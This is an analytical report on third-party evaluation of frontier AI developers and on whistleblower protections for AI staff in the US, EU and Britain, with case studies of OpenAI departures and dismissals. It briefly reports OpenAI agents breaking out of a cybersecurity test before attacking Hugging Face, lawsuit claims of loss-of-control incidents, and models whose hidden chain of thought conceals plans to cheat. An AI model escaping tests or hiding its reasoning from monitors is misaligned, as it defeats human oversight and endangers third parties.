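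Critics focused on the assessors' access to staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, where staff talk to each other. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee outside the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to meet other staff, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

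This restriction matters most for an incident responder with something to report. At Anthropic, the responder can tell METR over lunch. At OpenAI, contact from a responder who isn't on the list would trigger a notice to the company. Responders have reason to be wary of that, because in October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information. One of the three had been in touch with outside evaluators. The researchers deny the accusation (Financial Express reports both sides).

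OpenAI's caution has a reasonable basis, because outsiders with wide access pose an insider risk too. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) cites a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Vetting evaluators and logging what they open would address this danger. Choosing which employees they may talk to does much less for security, and it also protects the company from embarrassment.

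### Government testing before release

The US government also tests frontier models, through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to give CAISI their unreleased models, as Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to testing. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, and for some of them developers had reduced the safeguards so that testers could see what the model would do without them, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

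CAISI's testers work for a public authority and are paid with public money, so the developer cannot use their salaries to pressure them. But CAISI has no permanent legal standing, and companies take part by choice. Its testers see the models a company hands over, so they learn little about an altered security log or an incident that managers chose not to disclose.

An executive order of June 2026 asked developers to give the government access to their models up to 30 days before release. The White House finished the framework for these reviews by the beginning of August but kept it confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say who took part. Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and found the process productive. Nobody outside the government and OpenAI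 can check what the testers found, or whether OpenAI changed anything because of it.

Public appointment can also expose officials to political pressure. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, gave up his Anthropic equity to become CAISI's director. The White House forced him out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. It was legitimate to ask about his past employment, but a director whom politicians can remove that easily may hesitate to publish findings they dislike.

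### Why an embedded evaluator is not a public authority

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. Unlike METR, those inspectors work for agencies that have a legal right to see a bank's records and can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice. A banker who lies to the inspectors can go to prison. National banks fund their main federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, but the fees are compulsory, so a bank cannot withhold payment when it dislikes a finding.

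METR's researchers are not on Anthropic's payroll, and Anthropic cannot dismiss them from METR. But Anthropic chose METR, and Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. He adds that METR is too small for the job and too close to the people it examines. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the standards that accountants must meet.

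He goes too far in concluding that METR cannot be a meaningful check. He wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms, and the right to publish without approval gives METR leverage, because ending the arrangement just after a critical report would embarrass Anthropic. That leverage is greatest while the public is watching and the company cares about its reputation for safety. Social closeness is a harder problem, and using government officials does not solve it. A review that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned in 2009 found its own bank supervisors too deferential to the banks.

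Evaluators can help staff raise problems even without legal powers. Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees sometimes tell an outside reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management, but warn that staff may censor themselves. METR, however, is a private organisation. It may publish what an employee tells it, and may tell a regulator if its contract allows, but it can't protect the employee's job or order Anthropic to act on the information.

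Another weak point is that the full findings go to a body within OpenAI. Transluce will give its unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes about access to the same committee. The committee may be more independent than OpenAI's managers, but it belongs to the same organisation. A state attorney general has some power over a charitable foundation and might in time obtain the report. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the week OpenAI announced the assessments, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In a lawsuit, a court can order a company to hand over documents and can order its employees to testify, including those who are not on an approved list.

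Legislators could turn the private arrangement into a public one without hiring hundreds of inspectors. They could require each large developer to admit an evaluator from a regulator's list, and fund the work through a levy so that no developer pays its evaluator directly. The evaluator would send serious findings to the regulator unredacted, and the developer could not end the visit without the regulator's consent. The regulator would still need a few people who can understand the reports, and the legal power to act on them.

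## What whistleblower law protects

Whistleblower law tries to protect the jobs of employees who report concerns. An outside evaluator can listen to those concerns but can't offer that protection. The law treats certain reports as protected disclosures, so the employer may not punish the person who made them. Lawyers call such punishment retaliation, whether it is dismissal, demotion, a lawsuit or some other harm.

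The United States has no general law protecting whistleblowers at private companies. Congress has passed laws for particular industries, such as airlines and nuclear power, and for particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, but none for AI. States have added their own laws. An engineer's protection therefore depends on where she works, who her employer's customers are and what she reports.

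Suppose a security engineer at a large frontier developer in California discovers that a contractor had access to the weights of an unreleased model for three weeks. The logs don't show whether the contractor copied them. Her managers cut off access and decide to tell nobody. She thinks someone outside the company should know.

### The parts of a whistleblower statute

A whistleblower statute sets out who is covered, what they may report, who may receive the report, how sure they must be, and what remedies they have if the employer retaliates. An employee who reports something the statute does not cover, or reports to someone it does not allow, usually has no claim, however serious the danger.

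Some statutes cover only employees, which leaves out the contractors who fill many security and testing posts at AI companies. Most require whistleblowers to reasonably believe what they report. An engineer who turns out to be wrong is still protected if a sensible person with the same information could have thought the same.

The usual remedies are reinstatement, lost pay and legal costs. Whether an employee wins them depends heavily on the burden of proof, because managers rarely write down that they dismissed someone for reporting. Under several federal statutes, the employee only has to show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

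### Dangers that break no law

California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees who report a suspected breach of federal, state or local law to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. It applies even when reporting problems is part of the employee's job, as it usually is for a security engineer. But the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the statute does not protect employees who report a danger to the public that breaks no law.

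An engineer who sees a dangerous steam boiler can usually name the rule its owner has broken, because regulators have had more than a century to write detailed rules for boilers. Few such rules exist for frontier models. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes this complaint and adds a more recent example. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an OpenAI employee who warned the government that the company's agents might break out of a cybersecurity test, as they did before attacking Hugging Face in July 2026.

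Federal employees have had broader protection since 1978. They may report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" even if no one has broken a law. Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, told The Washington Post in 2003 that she had too few officers to keep parks and parkways safe, and the Interior Department dismissed her. A federal appeals court considered how likely, imminent and serious the harm was, and ruled in 2010 that she had disclosed such a danger. She won her job back the next year.

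This test suits some AI risks better than others. An evaluator who has watched a model give working instructions for a pathogen can describe a specific danger. A researcher who expects AI systems to escape human control within a decade is predicting a distant and disputed harm, which a court might well call speculative. The security engineer's case lies between these two. A thief could run the model without its safeguards, but the engineer can't show that anyone stole it.

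### SB 53, part by part

SB 53 gives some AI staff in California a narrower version of this protection. It covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". For this purpose, critical safety incidents include unauthorised access to weights that causes a loss of property, so the Institute for Law & AI thinks a court could include anyone who works on information security. A court could instead limit the protection to the few people who work on catastrophic risk. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the definition of a covered employee quite narrow. An engineer who guards the weights has a good claim to be covered, unlike a salesperson who hears about a security lapse.

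The definition excludes contractors, although the Institute thinks someone working full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court to treat them as an employee. Outside evaluators have no protection.

A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety if it stems from a catastrophic risk. Under Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, the threshold is the same as for incident reports, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. A danger that would kill hundreds of people in separate incidents doesn't qualify, nor does a cyberattack of any scale that a person directs the model to carry out. The Institute notes that New York's law covers significant harm to even one person.

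The engineer could argue that her employer's careless storage of the weights created a catastrophic risk, because a thief could use the model to help make a biological weapon. The company would reply that nobody has shown that the weights were stolen, and that its activities pose no danger now that the contractor's access has ended.

She would probably do better to report a breach of SB 53 itself. The statute requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights. If the company committed in its framework to giving only approved staff access to the weights, the three weeks of access may have breached that commitment, and therefore state law. Section 1102.5 would then protect any employee who reported the breach, even one outside SB 53's definition of a covered employee.

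The text of the statute at FindLaw lists four permitted recipients:

- the state attorney general
- a federal authority
- a person with authority over the employee
- another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem

The Institute doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress. The list also omits California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own incident reports. Under section 1102.5, staff can report a breach of the law to that office, but not a lawful danger. They may also call the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. If nobody has broken the law, even a protected report may achieve little, because the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene, according to the Institute.

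Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel for covered employees. The company must update the person who made the report every month, and share reports and responses with its officers and directors every quarter, except anyone accused in the report. The engineer's report would therefore reach the board even if her managers wanted the lapse forgotten. Anonymity would do little to protect her, because few people saw those logs, and the Institute notes that SB 53 does not expressly forbid companies to look for the source. Good faith is enough to use the channel, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause, which is harder to show.

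Lawsuits under SB 53 use the employee-friendly burden of proof described above. The employee can ask for an order stopping the retaliation while the case continues, and the judge must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other staff into silence. An appeal does not suspend the order. A separate California law presumes that punishing someone within 90 days of a report under section 1102.5 is retaliation, unless the employer rebuts that presumption.

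The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, compared with $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. A $10,000 fine would do little to deter a company with revenue above $500 million, so the main deterrent is the employee's own lawsuit.

### Broader laws in New York, Illinois and Britain

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects current and former employees and individual contractors who report a breach of the law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They can report to regulators, prosecutors, members of Congress and state legislators, among others.

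Section 740 of New York's labor law usually requires an employee to try to tell a supervisor first and give the company a reasonable chance to fix the problem, unless the employee reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will do nothing. The engineer has reason to believe this of her managers. But the section is meant for people who work in New York, so she probably could not rely on it in California.

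Sayidali and colleagues say that state whistleblower laws protect only reports of illegality, except in New York. But Illinois has also protected reports of substantial and specific dangers since 2025. In Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, workers may report a danger to anyone's health or safety without identifying a broken law. British law also protects some disclosures to the press, if the worker is not acting for personal gain and going to the press is reasonable in the circumstances.

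### The EU directive and the AI Office's tool

The EU's whistleblower directive, Directive 2019/1937, has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects employees, contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers and people who work for a company's suppliers. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation for someone else's report. Each EU country applies the directive through its own legislation, so the details vary.

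The directive is closer in breadth to New York's law than its requirement of a breach suggests, because a breach can include conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without technically violating it, and the AI Act's rules are broad. Article 55, for example, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity. An engineer in Paris who found that a contractor had been able to access such a model's weights for three weeks would have reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of that duty.

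She could report internally or go straight to the authorities. In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office opened an online tool that accepts anonymous, encrypted reports in any official EU language. The Office's staff can send the whistleblower questions through a secure inbox. The directive treats a report to an EU body like a report to a national authority.

The law generally protects employees who go public only if the authorities have taken no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. Employees need not wait if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that reporting to the authorities would bring retaliation or have little prospect of success. If the employer then punishes the employee, the court presumes retaliation unless the employer shows that it had other good reasons.

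An engineer in California can also use the AI Office's tool, but it wouldn't protect her from being fired. A French or Irish court is unlikely to have power over her dismissal by an American employer, and section 1102.5 protects only reports of breaches of American law.

### Staff of federal contractors

Two federal statutes protect employees of companies that do business with the US government. 10 USC 4701 covers contractors to the Defense Department and NASA, and 41 USC 4712 covers most other contractors and recipients of federal grants. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Many staff at frontier developers may therefore have this protection without knowing it.

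Both statutes protect employees who report a breach of law related to a federal contract, gross waste of federal money, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. As worded, they do not require the danger to arise from the contract, although a court might require some connection. The employee can report to a member of Congress, the agency's inspector general, an official who oversees the contract, law enforcement, a court, or someone at the company who is responsible for investigating misconduct. An employee who suffers retaliation complains first to the inspector general and can later go to court.

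These statutes could give the security engineer a protected route to Congress, which she may not have under Californian law. On 20 November 2026, President Trump ordered federal contractors to consult his administration about inquiries from Congress and to withhold communications that the White House considers privileged. A company that refuses could lose its contracts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026). An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so an employee's own report to a member of Congress should stay protected. But the order gives a nervous company a reason to warn its staff against talking to Congress, and few engineers will know that the statute takes precedence.

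### Confidentiality agreements and trade secrets

An employee protected from dismissal may still fear a lawsuit for breaking a confidentiality agreement. Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) forbids anyone to hinder a person from reporting a possible breach of securities law to the agency, including by threatening to enforce such an agreement. The rule also covers private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over separation agreements that required departing staff to give up whistleblower awards.

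The rule would help the security engineer only if the lapse affected investors, for example because the company had told them that nobody outside its staff could reach the weights. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act has a similar limit. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains that the Act may protect staff of publicly traded companies who report securities fraud or breaches of SEC rules.

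A federal law, 18 USC 1833(b), makes a person immune from liability under federal and state trade-secret law for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of law. The engineer could therefore tell the attorney general how the contractor reached the weights. The immunity does not stop her employer from dismissing her or excuse her for breaking into a system to collect evidence. It also does not cover a report of a lawful danger. SB 53 bars her employer from retaliating for such a report or enforcing a contract that forbids it, but it cannot give her immunity under federal trade-secret law.

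### The bills before Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in 2025 with support from both parties. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report an "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability" internally or to a regulator, law enforcement or Congress.

An AI violation is a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. An AI security vulnerability is any lapse in security that could let someone acquire cutting-edge AI "by theft or other means". The second definition fits the engineer's case almost exactly, so she would not need to show that anyone broke a law, that a catastrophe occurred or that the contractor took anything.

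An employee who won would get reinstatement, double back pay and damages. The employer could not use a contract to waive these rights or force the dispute into private arbitration. The employee would first complain to the Labor Department, and could go to court if the department had not decided within 180 days.

The most detailed criticism comes from two non-profits that support the bill (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). They object to the phrase about failing to respond appropriately, because a company could point to any response, however cosmetic, and argue that the report was unprotected. The phrase does weaken protection for a safety researcher, though the bill requires only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. It would not affect the engineer, because the clause on security vulnerabilities doesn't contain it.

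Other gaps would affect more people. The bill covers breaches of federal law but not SB 53 or the other state AI laws. It leaves out evaluators who test a developer's models but work for another organisation. It doesn't mention immigration status, so an engineer on a visa could have to leave the country before she wins her case. Gitau and colleagues propose letting such employees stay and work for up to two years at a time while a complaint is pending.

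Pay in shares is a further problem, because a court might leave it out of back pay. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. Without the equity, double back pay would come to roughly $480,000 to $620,000 a year. The doubling would do little more than replace the missing shares, and it would not cover any rise in their value.

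Gitau and colleagues also want courts to be able to protect an employee's position while a case continues. The bill is better on this point than they suggest, because it borrows its procedure from an aviation statute that lets the Labor Department order preliminary reinstatement, although courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce such orders. The borrowed procedure may also cause employees to miss a deadline. The bill gives them up to six years to sue, but they must first file a complaint with the Labor Department, and the aviation statute allows only 90 days for that.

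Finally, the bill does not protect disclosures to the public. Federal employees such as Chambers, who spoke to a newspaper, have this protection, although Gitau and colleagues call it unprecedented in the United States. They propose extending it to AI staff when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues praise the amendment for covering contractors, but Grassley's original bill also covers independent contractors.

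A third proposal, the Great American AI Act, is a 269-page draft by House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Its table of contents lists whistleblower protections alongside rules on transparency and outside verification (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). Sayidali and colleagues count the draft as progress only "to an extent".

None of the three had become law by the start of December 2026. In late September Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and it was still pending on 5 November (Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026). The defence bill was unfinished in mid-November (Legal 500, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, 2026), and a senior senator quoted in Defense Daily's *Kaine* expected Congress to settle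 it together with defence spending. Obernolte and Trahan split their draft into separate bills. Several cleared a House committee in the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) expect this to bring much more scrutiny of AI companies.

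### Whether federal law would remove state protection

Congress can pre-empt, or override, state laws. For three years, the Great American AI Act would pre-empt state laws on how companies build AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the draft could override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's office told Saxena that federal rules would replace them.

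Its safety rules moved into the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), section 9(b) would bar states from imposing risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. Trahan published a revised version on 19 November that would let more protective state laws stand. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, so the two versions are still competing.

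SB 53's ban on retaliation is an employment rule, and section 9(b) as described does not obviously reach it. The general protection in section 1102.5 is safer still because it applies to every industry. But the engineer's best argument is that her employer broke SB 53's rules on safety frameworks, and if Congress overrode those rules, she would have no breach of them to report. Section 1102.5 also covers breaches of federal law, so a federal duty to secure the weights would protect her just as well. Without a similar federal duty, her protection would be weaker, even if the federal law never mentioned whistleblowers.

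Pressure from Washington can also make states hesitate to legislate. A Utah bill would have given AI whistleblowers a right to sue and set other safety rules. It died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", Broadband Breakfast reports.

### Whom the engineer can tell

The table shows how these laws apply to the engineer's case, assuming that nothing she reveals is classified and that she has reasonable grounds for her belief. The contractor statutes would apply only if her company had a federal contract or grant.

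| Law | Regulator | Legislator | Outside evaluator | Journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California law, including SB 53 | Yes for a suspected breach of law; doubtful for a danger alone | Doubtful, unless a committee is holding an inquiry into a breach | No | No |
| New York section 740, if she worked there | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Federal contractor statutes | Yes for an inspector general, contract official or law enforcement | Yes for Congress; no for state legislators | No | No |
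| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if enacted | Yes | Yes for Congress; state legislators are not listed | Arguable if the evaluator works for the company | No |
| EU directive, if she worked in the EU | Yes | Generally no | Only if the evaluator runs the company's reporting channel | Yes, in limited circumstances |

Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR, an outside evaluator, so an engineer who did so would be unlikely to break her confidentiality agreement. But no American statute on the list clearly forbids Anthropic to dismiss her for what she said. Grassley's bill protects reports to people "working for the employer" who can investigate. A consulting firm that the developer pays might therefore qualify more easily than an independent non-profit, though a worried employee would want the opposite.

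In California today, the engineer's safest course is to identify which part of its published framework the company seems to have broken and report the apparent breach confidentially to the attorney general, preferably with a lawyer's help. If she gives the same information to a newspaper first, she may lose her protection even if it is all true.

### If the information is classified

Suppose the contractor reached a copy of the model on a classified Defense Department network, and the engineer can't explain the lapse without describing that network. Giving those details to a journalist could be a federal crime punishable by up to 10 years in prison. American courts have not accepted a general defence that the disclosure served the public interest.

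A company can also encounter secrets without a government contract. The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. An evaluator who persuaded a model to design part of a warhead might therefore be barred from showing the result to a reporter, or even to a colleague without a security clearance.

The engineer may give classified information only to someone with the authority to receive it. That normally rules out an outside evaluator, and it may rule out California's attorney general, because a state law cannot authorise the engineer to reveal federal secrets. The Defense Department's inspector general is a better choice and has secure systems for receiving classified complaints. Members of Congress do not need security clearances, but their aides do, and the executive branch claims some control over which secrets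 members may see. The EU directive does not change the rules on classified information. The engineer can still report unclassified facts through the ordinary channels, but she could be prosecuted if she misjudges which facts are classified.

If the work was for an intelligence agency, the two contractor statutes do not apply. A separate law lets the agency's staff and contractors take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. If it does, the head of the agency has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the person may contact the committees directly, but must first tell the inspector general and follow the agency's instructions for contacting the committees securely.

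Another statute forbids retaliation against intelligence contractors' employees who make lawful disclosures of this kind, but it leaves enforcement to the president. The agency also may not withdraw a clearance to punish a lawful report. Since *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, however, courts have rarely examined an agency's reasons for withdrawing a clearance, so an engineer who lost hers would mostly have to persuade officials in the same executive branch that her report was the real reason.

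## What happens to staff who report

Whistleblower laws mostly operate after an employee has lost her job, when she sues to get it back. An engineer deciding whether to report a danger also wants to know how often people who report suffer for it, and how often anyone acts on their reports.

### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied 30 past whistleblowers to work out how a government office for reports about AI should operate. They picked the cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and the other from the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Each typically took 90 minutes to three hours to research, mainly from interviews and press reports.

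| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation they reported | At least 90 per cent |
| Had a moral motive | At least 87 per cent |
| Had a grudge | At least 33 per cent |
| Had a financial motive | 27 per cent |
| Made their first report to an outsider | 50 per cent |
| Made their last report to an outsider | At least 83 per cent |
| Sought anonymity | 13 per cent |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67 per cent |
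| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30 per cent |
| Saw their career suffer | 43–57 per cent |
| Saw their career benefit | 17–30 per cent |

The ranges reflect cases where the sources were unclear. The lower figure counts all these cases as a no, and the higher one counts them as a yes.

Most of the insiders were executives or mid-level employees, and at least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Fear of retaliation, social pressure and doubt that anyone would act each appeared in at least 40 per cent of cases. A law against retaliation would not reassure an engineer who expects the regulator to ignore her report.

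The 57–67 per cent comes from notable whistleblowers, so it does not estimate an AI engineer's own risk. The sample leaves out employees whose managers thanked them and fixed the problem, as well as those who were dismissed and never heard from again, so the true rate of retaliation could be higher or lower. It also contains nobody who stayed silent, so it cannot show what makes people speak. Beri and Baker acknowledge these limits, and point out that research without the same bias towards famous cases has also found that whistleblowers tend to report internally before going outside.

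The figure for anonymity is especially weak evidence of how many people would use an official anonymous channel, because all four who sought anonymity went to journalists or to WikiLeaks. Two of the four later lost their anonymity.

Beri and Baker make ten recommendations, including that the office pay rewards, accept anonymous reports, protect its computers, hire enough staff, advertise itself and advise people before they report. They also recommend a ban on retaliation, and witness protection for people who face threats of violence. They base the witness protection proposal on four cases involving death threats, while the evidence for rewards comes mostly from other research.

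### Whether rewards bring more reports

Only four of the 30 whistleblowers used a process that could have paid them. Larger studies of fraud are more informative. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 per cent of them, auditors 10 per cent and the SEC 7 per cent.

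Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, but only 14 per cent in other industries. Health care companies do much of their business with the government, and the False Claims Act gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of the money it recovers. Rewards may not explain the whole gap, because the two groups also differ in other ways. In 82 per cent of the cases where the employee was named, they were dismissed, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

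A reward could also attract false reports. Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found that stronger financial incentives under the False Claims Act led to more lawsuits, and the government joined and settled a larger share of them. If money had mainly attracted bad claims, that share should have fallen. A review of experiments cited by Beri and Baker found mixed evidence on whether payment weakens people's moral motives.

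The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. The same formula would work badly under California's SB 53, which caps fines at $1 million per violation. A 30 per cent share of that is $300,000, little more than six months' pay for an engineer at Anthropic, going by the self-reported median of $557,000. Raising the percentage would not help much, because even the whole fine is less than two years' pay. (Beri and Baker warn against paying more than the fine, since an employee and a company could then break the law together and split the profit.)

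There would also be no fine to share with the person who reported a danger if the danger was legal. Legislators who wanted to reward reports of serious but legal dangers would have to pay for the rewards out of public funds, and someone would have to decide which warnings deserved one.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from criticising the company for life and from mentioning that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose shares that had already vested.

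Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had resigned the month before because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, he said he had given up equity to be able to criticise the company. He later estimated that the equity was about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. Transformer counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left, so the agreements could have silenced a well-informed group.

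Sam Altman apologised, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he had not known about the clause. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that allowed OpenAI to take shares back. Within days the company released most former employees from the promise. OpenAI's never having carried out the threat is weak evidence that the threat was harmless, because the company had no reason to carry it out against employees who kept quiet.

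In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had also made staff give up whistleblower awards and get the company's consent before passing information to regulators. If so, the agreements probably broke the SEC's rule against hindering reports. That month a group of senators, in a letter from the Office of Senator Schatz, noted that OpenAI requires its suppliers to have strict policies against retaliation and asked the company whether it followed the same practices itself.

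The staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who complained about whistleblower law in their open letter of June 2024 also wanted something from their employers. The letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat reprinted, asked AI companies for four promises:

- not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested pay
- to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
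- to let staff discuss risks in public, provided they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

The letter's last demand is the hardest for a company to accept, because it would let an employee decide that the other routes had failed and then publish a secret that a competitor could use. OpenAI largely met the first demand when it dropped its exit agreements. But all four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. The only current employee to sign by name worked at Google DeepMind.

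### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how people might control AI systems more capable than themselves. OpenAI dismissed him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. It was unclear at the time what they had allegedly leaked, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

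Aschenbrenner gave his version to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June. In 2023 he had written an internal memo that called OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" against theft by foreign states. After a serious security incident, he sent it to members of the board. Managers were unhappy about this, and the personnel department gave him a formal warning. He said that when the company dismissed him, it told him the memo was the reason it was firing him rather than warning him again.

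He said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document on safety that he had checked for secrets and then shared with three outside researchers for comment. He said that when he asked what in it was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028.

An OpenAI spokesperson told The New York Times in July 2024 that the former employee's security concerns "did not lead to his separation", and disputed his description of the company's security. The newspaper reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and stolen details about its technology. The company told its staff and board about the breach, but not the public or the FBI.

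The hack makes his worry seem more reasonable, but it does not settle why he lost his job. Nearly all the detail comes from him, and no court has examined either version. He took his concern only as far as the board and did not send the memo to any public authority, so none had a reason to ask what happened to him.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. Before joining the company, Korbak and Balesni led a 2025 paper on the "chain of thought", the reasoning that some AI models write out before they answer. Wang and senior people at several AI companies were co-authors. Reading a model's chain of thought can reveal that it plans to cheat. By the summer of 2026, staff at AI companies were discussing efforts to build models that reason for longer but write down fewer of their steps.

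The fullest account of what followed is a Wall Street Journal report, reprinted in the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid the more opaque designs. Balesni circulated it inside OpenAI and by August had helped write a similar one. He said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also said that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he then gave Greenblatt a copy without company secrets.

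Greenblatt also took part in METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for it. Korbak said he talked with Greenblatt on both OpenAI's internal Slack and Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that police had recently arrested a man accused of bugging the company's meeting rooms, which gave OpenAI another reason to worry about secrecy.

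Security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers' Signal chats with him were set to delete messages automatically. About a week later, on 1 October, OpenAI dismissed all three in separate meetings at the same hour.

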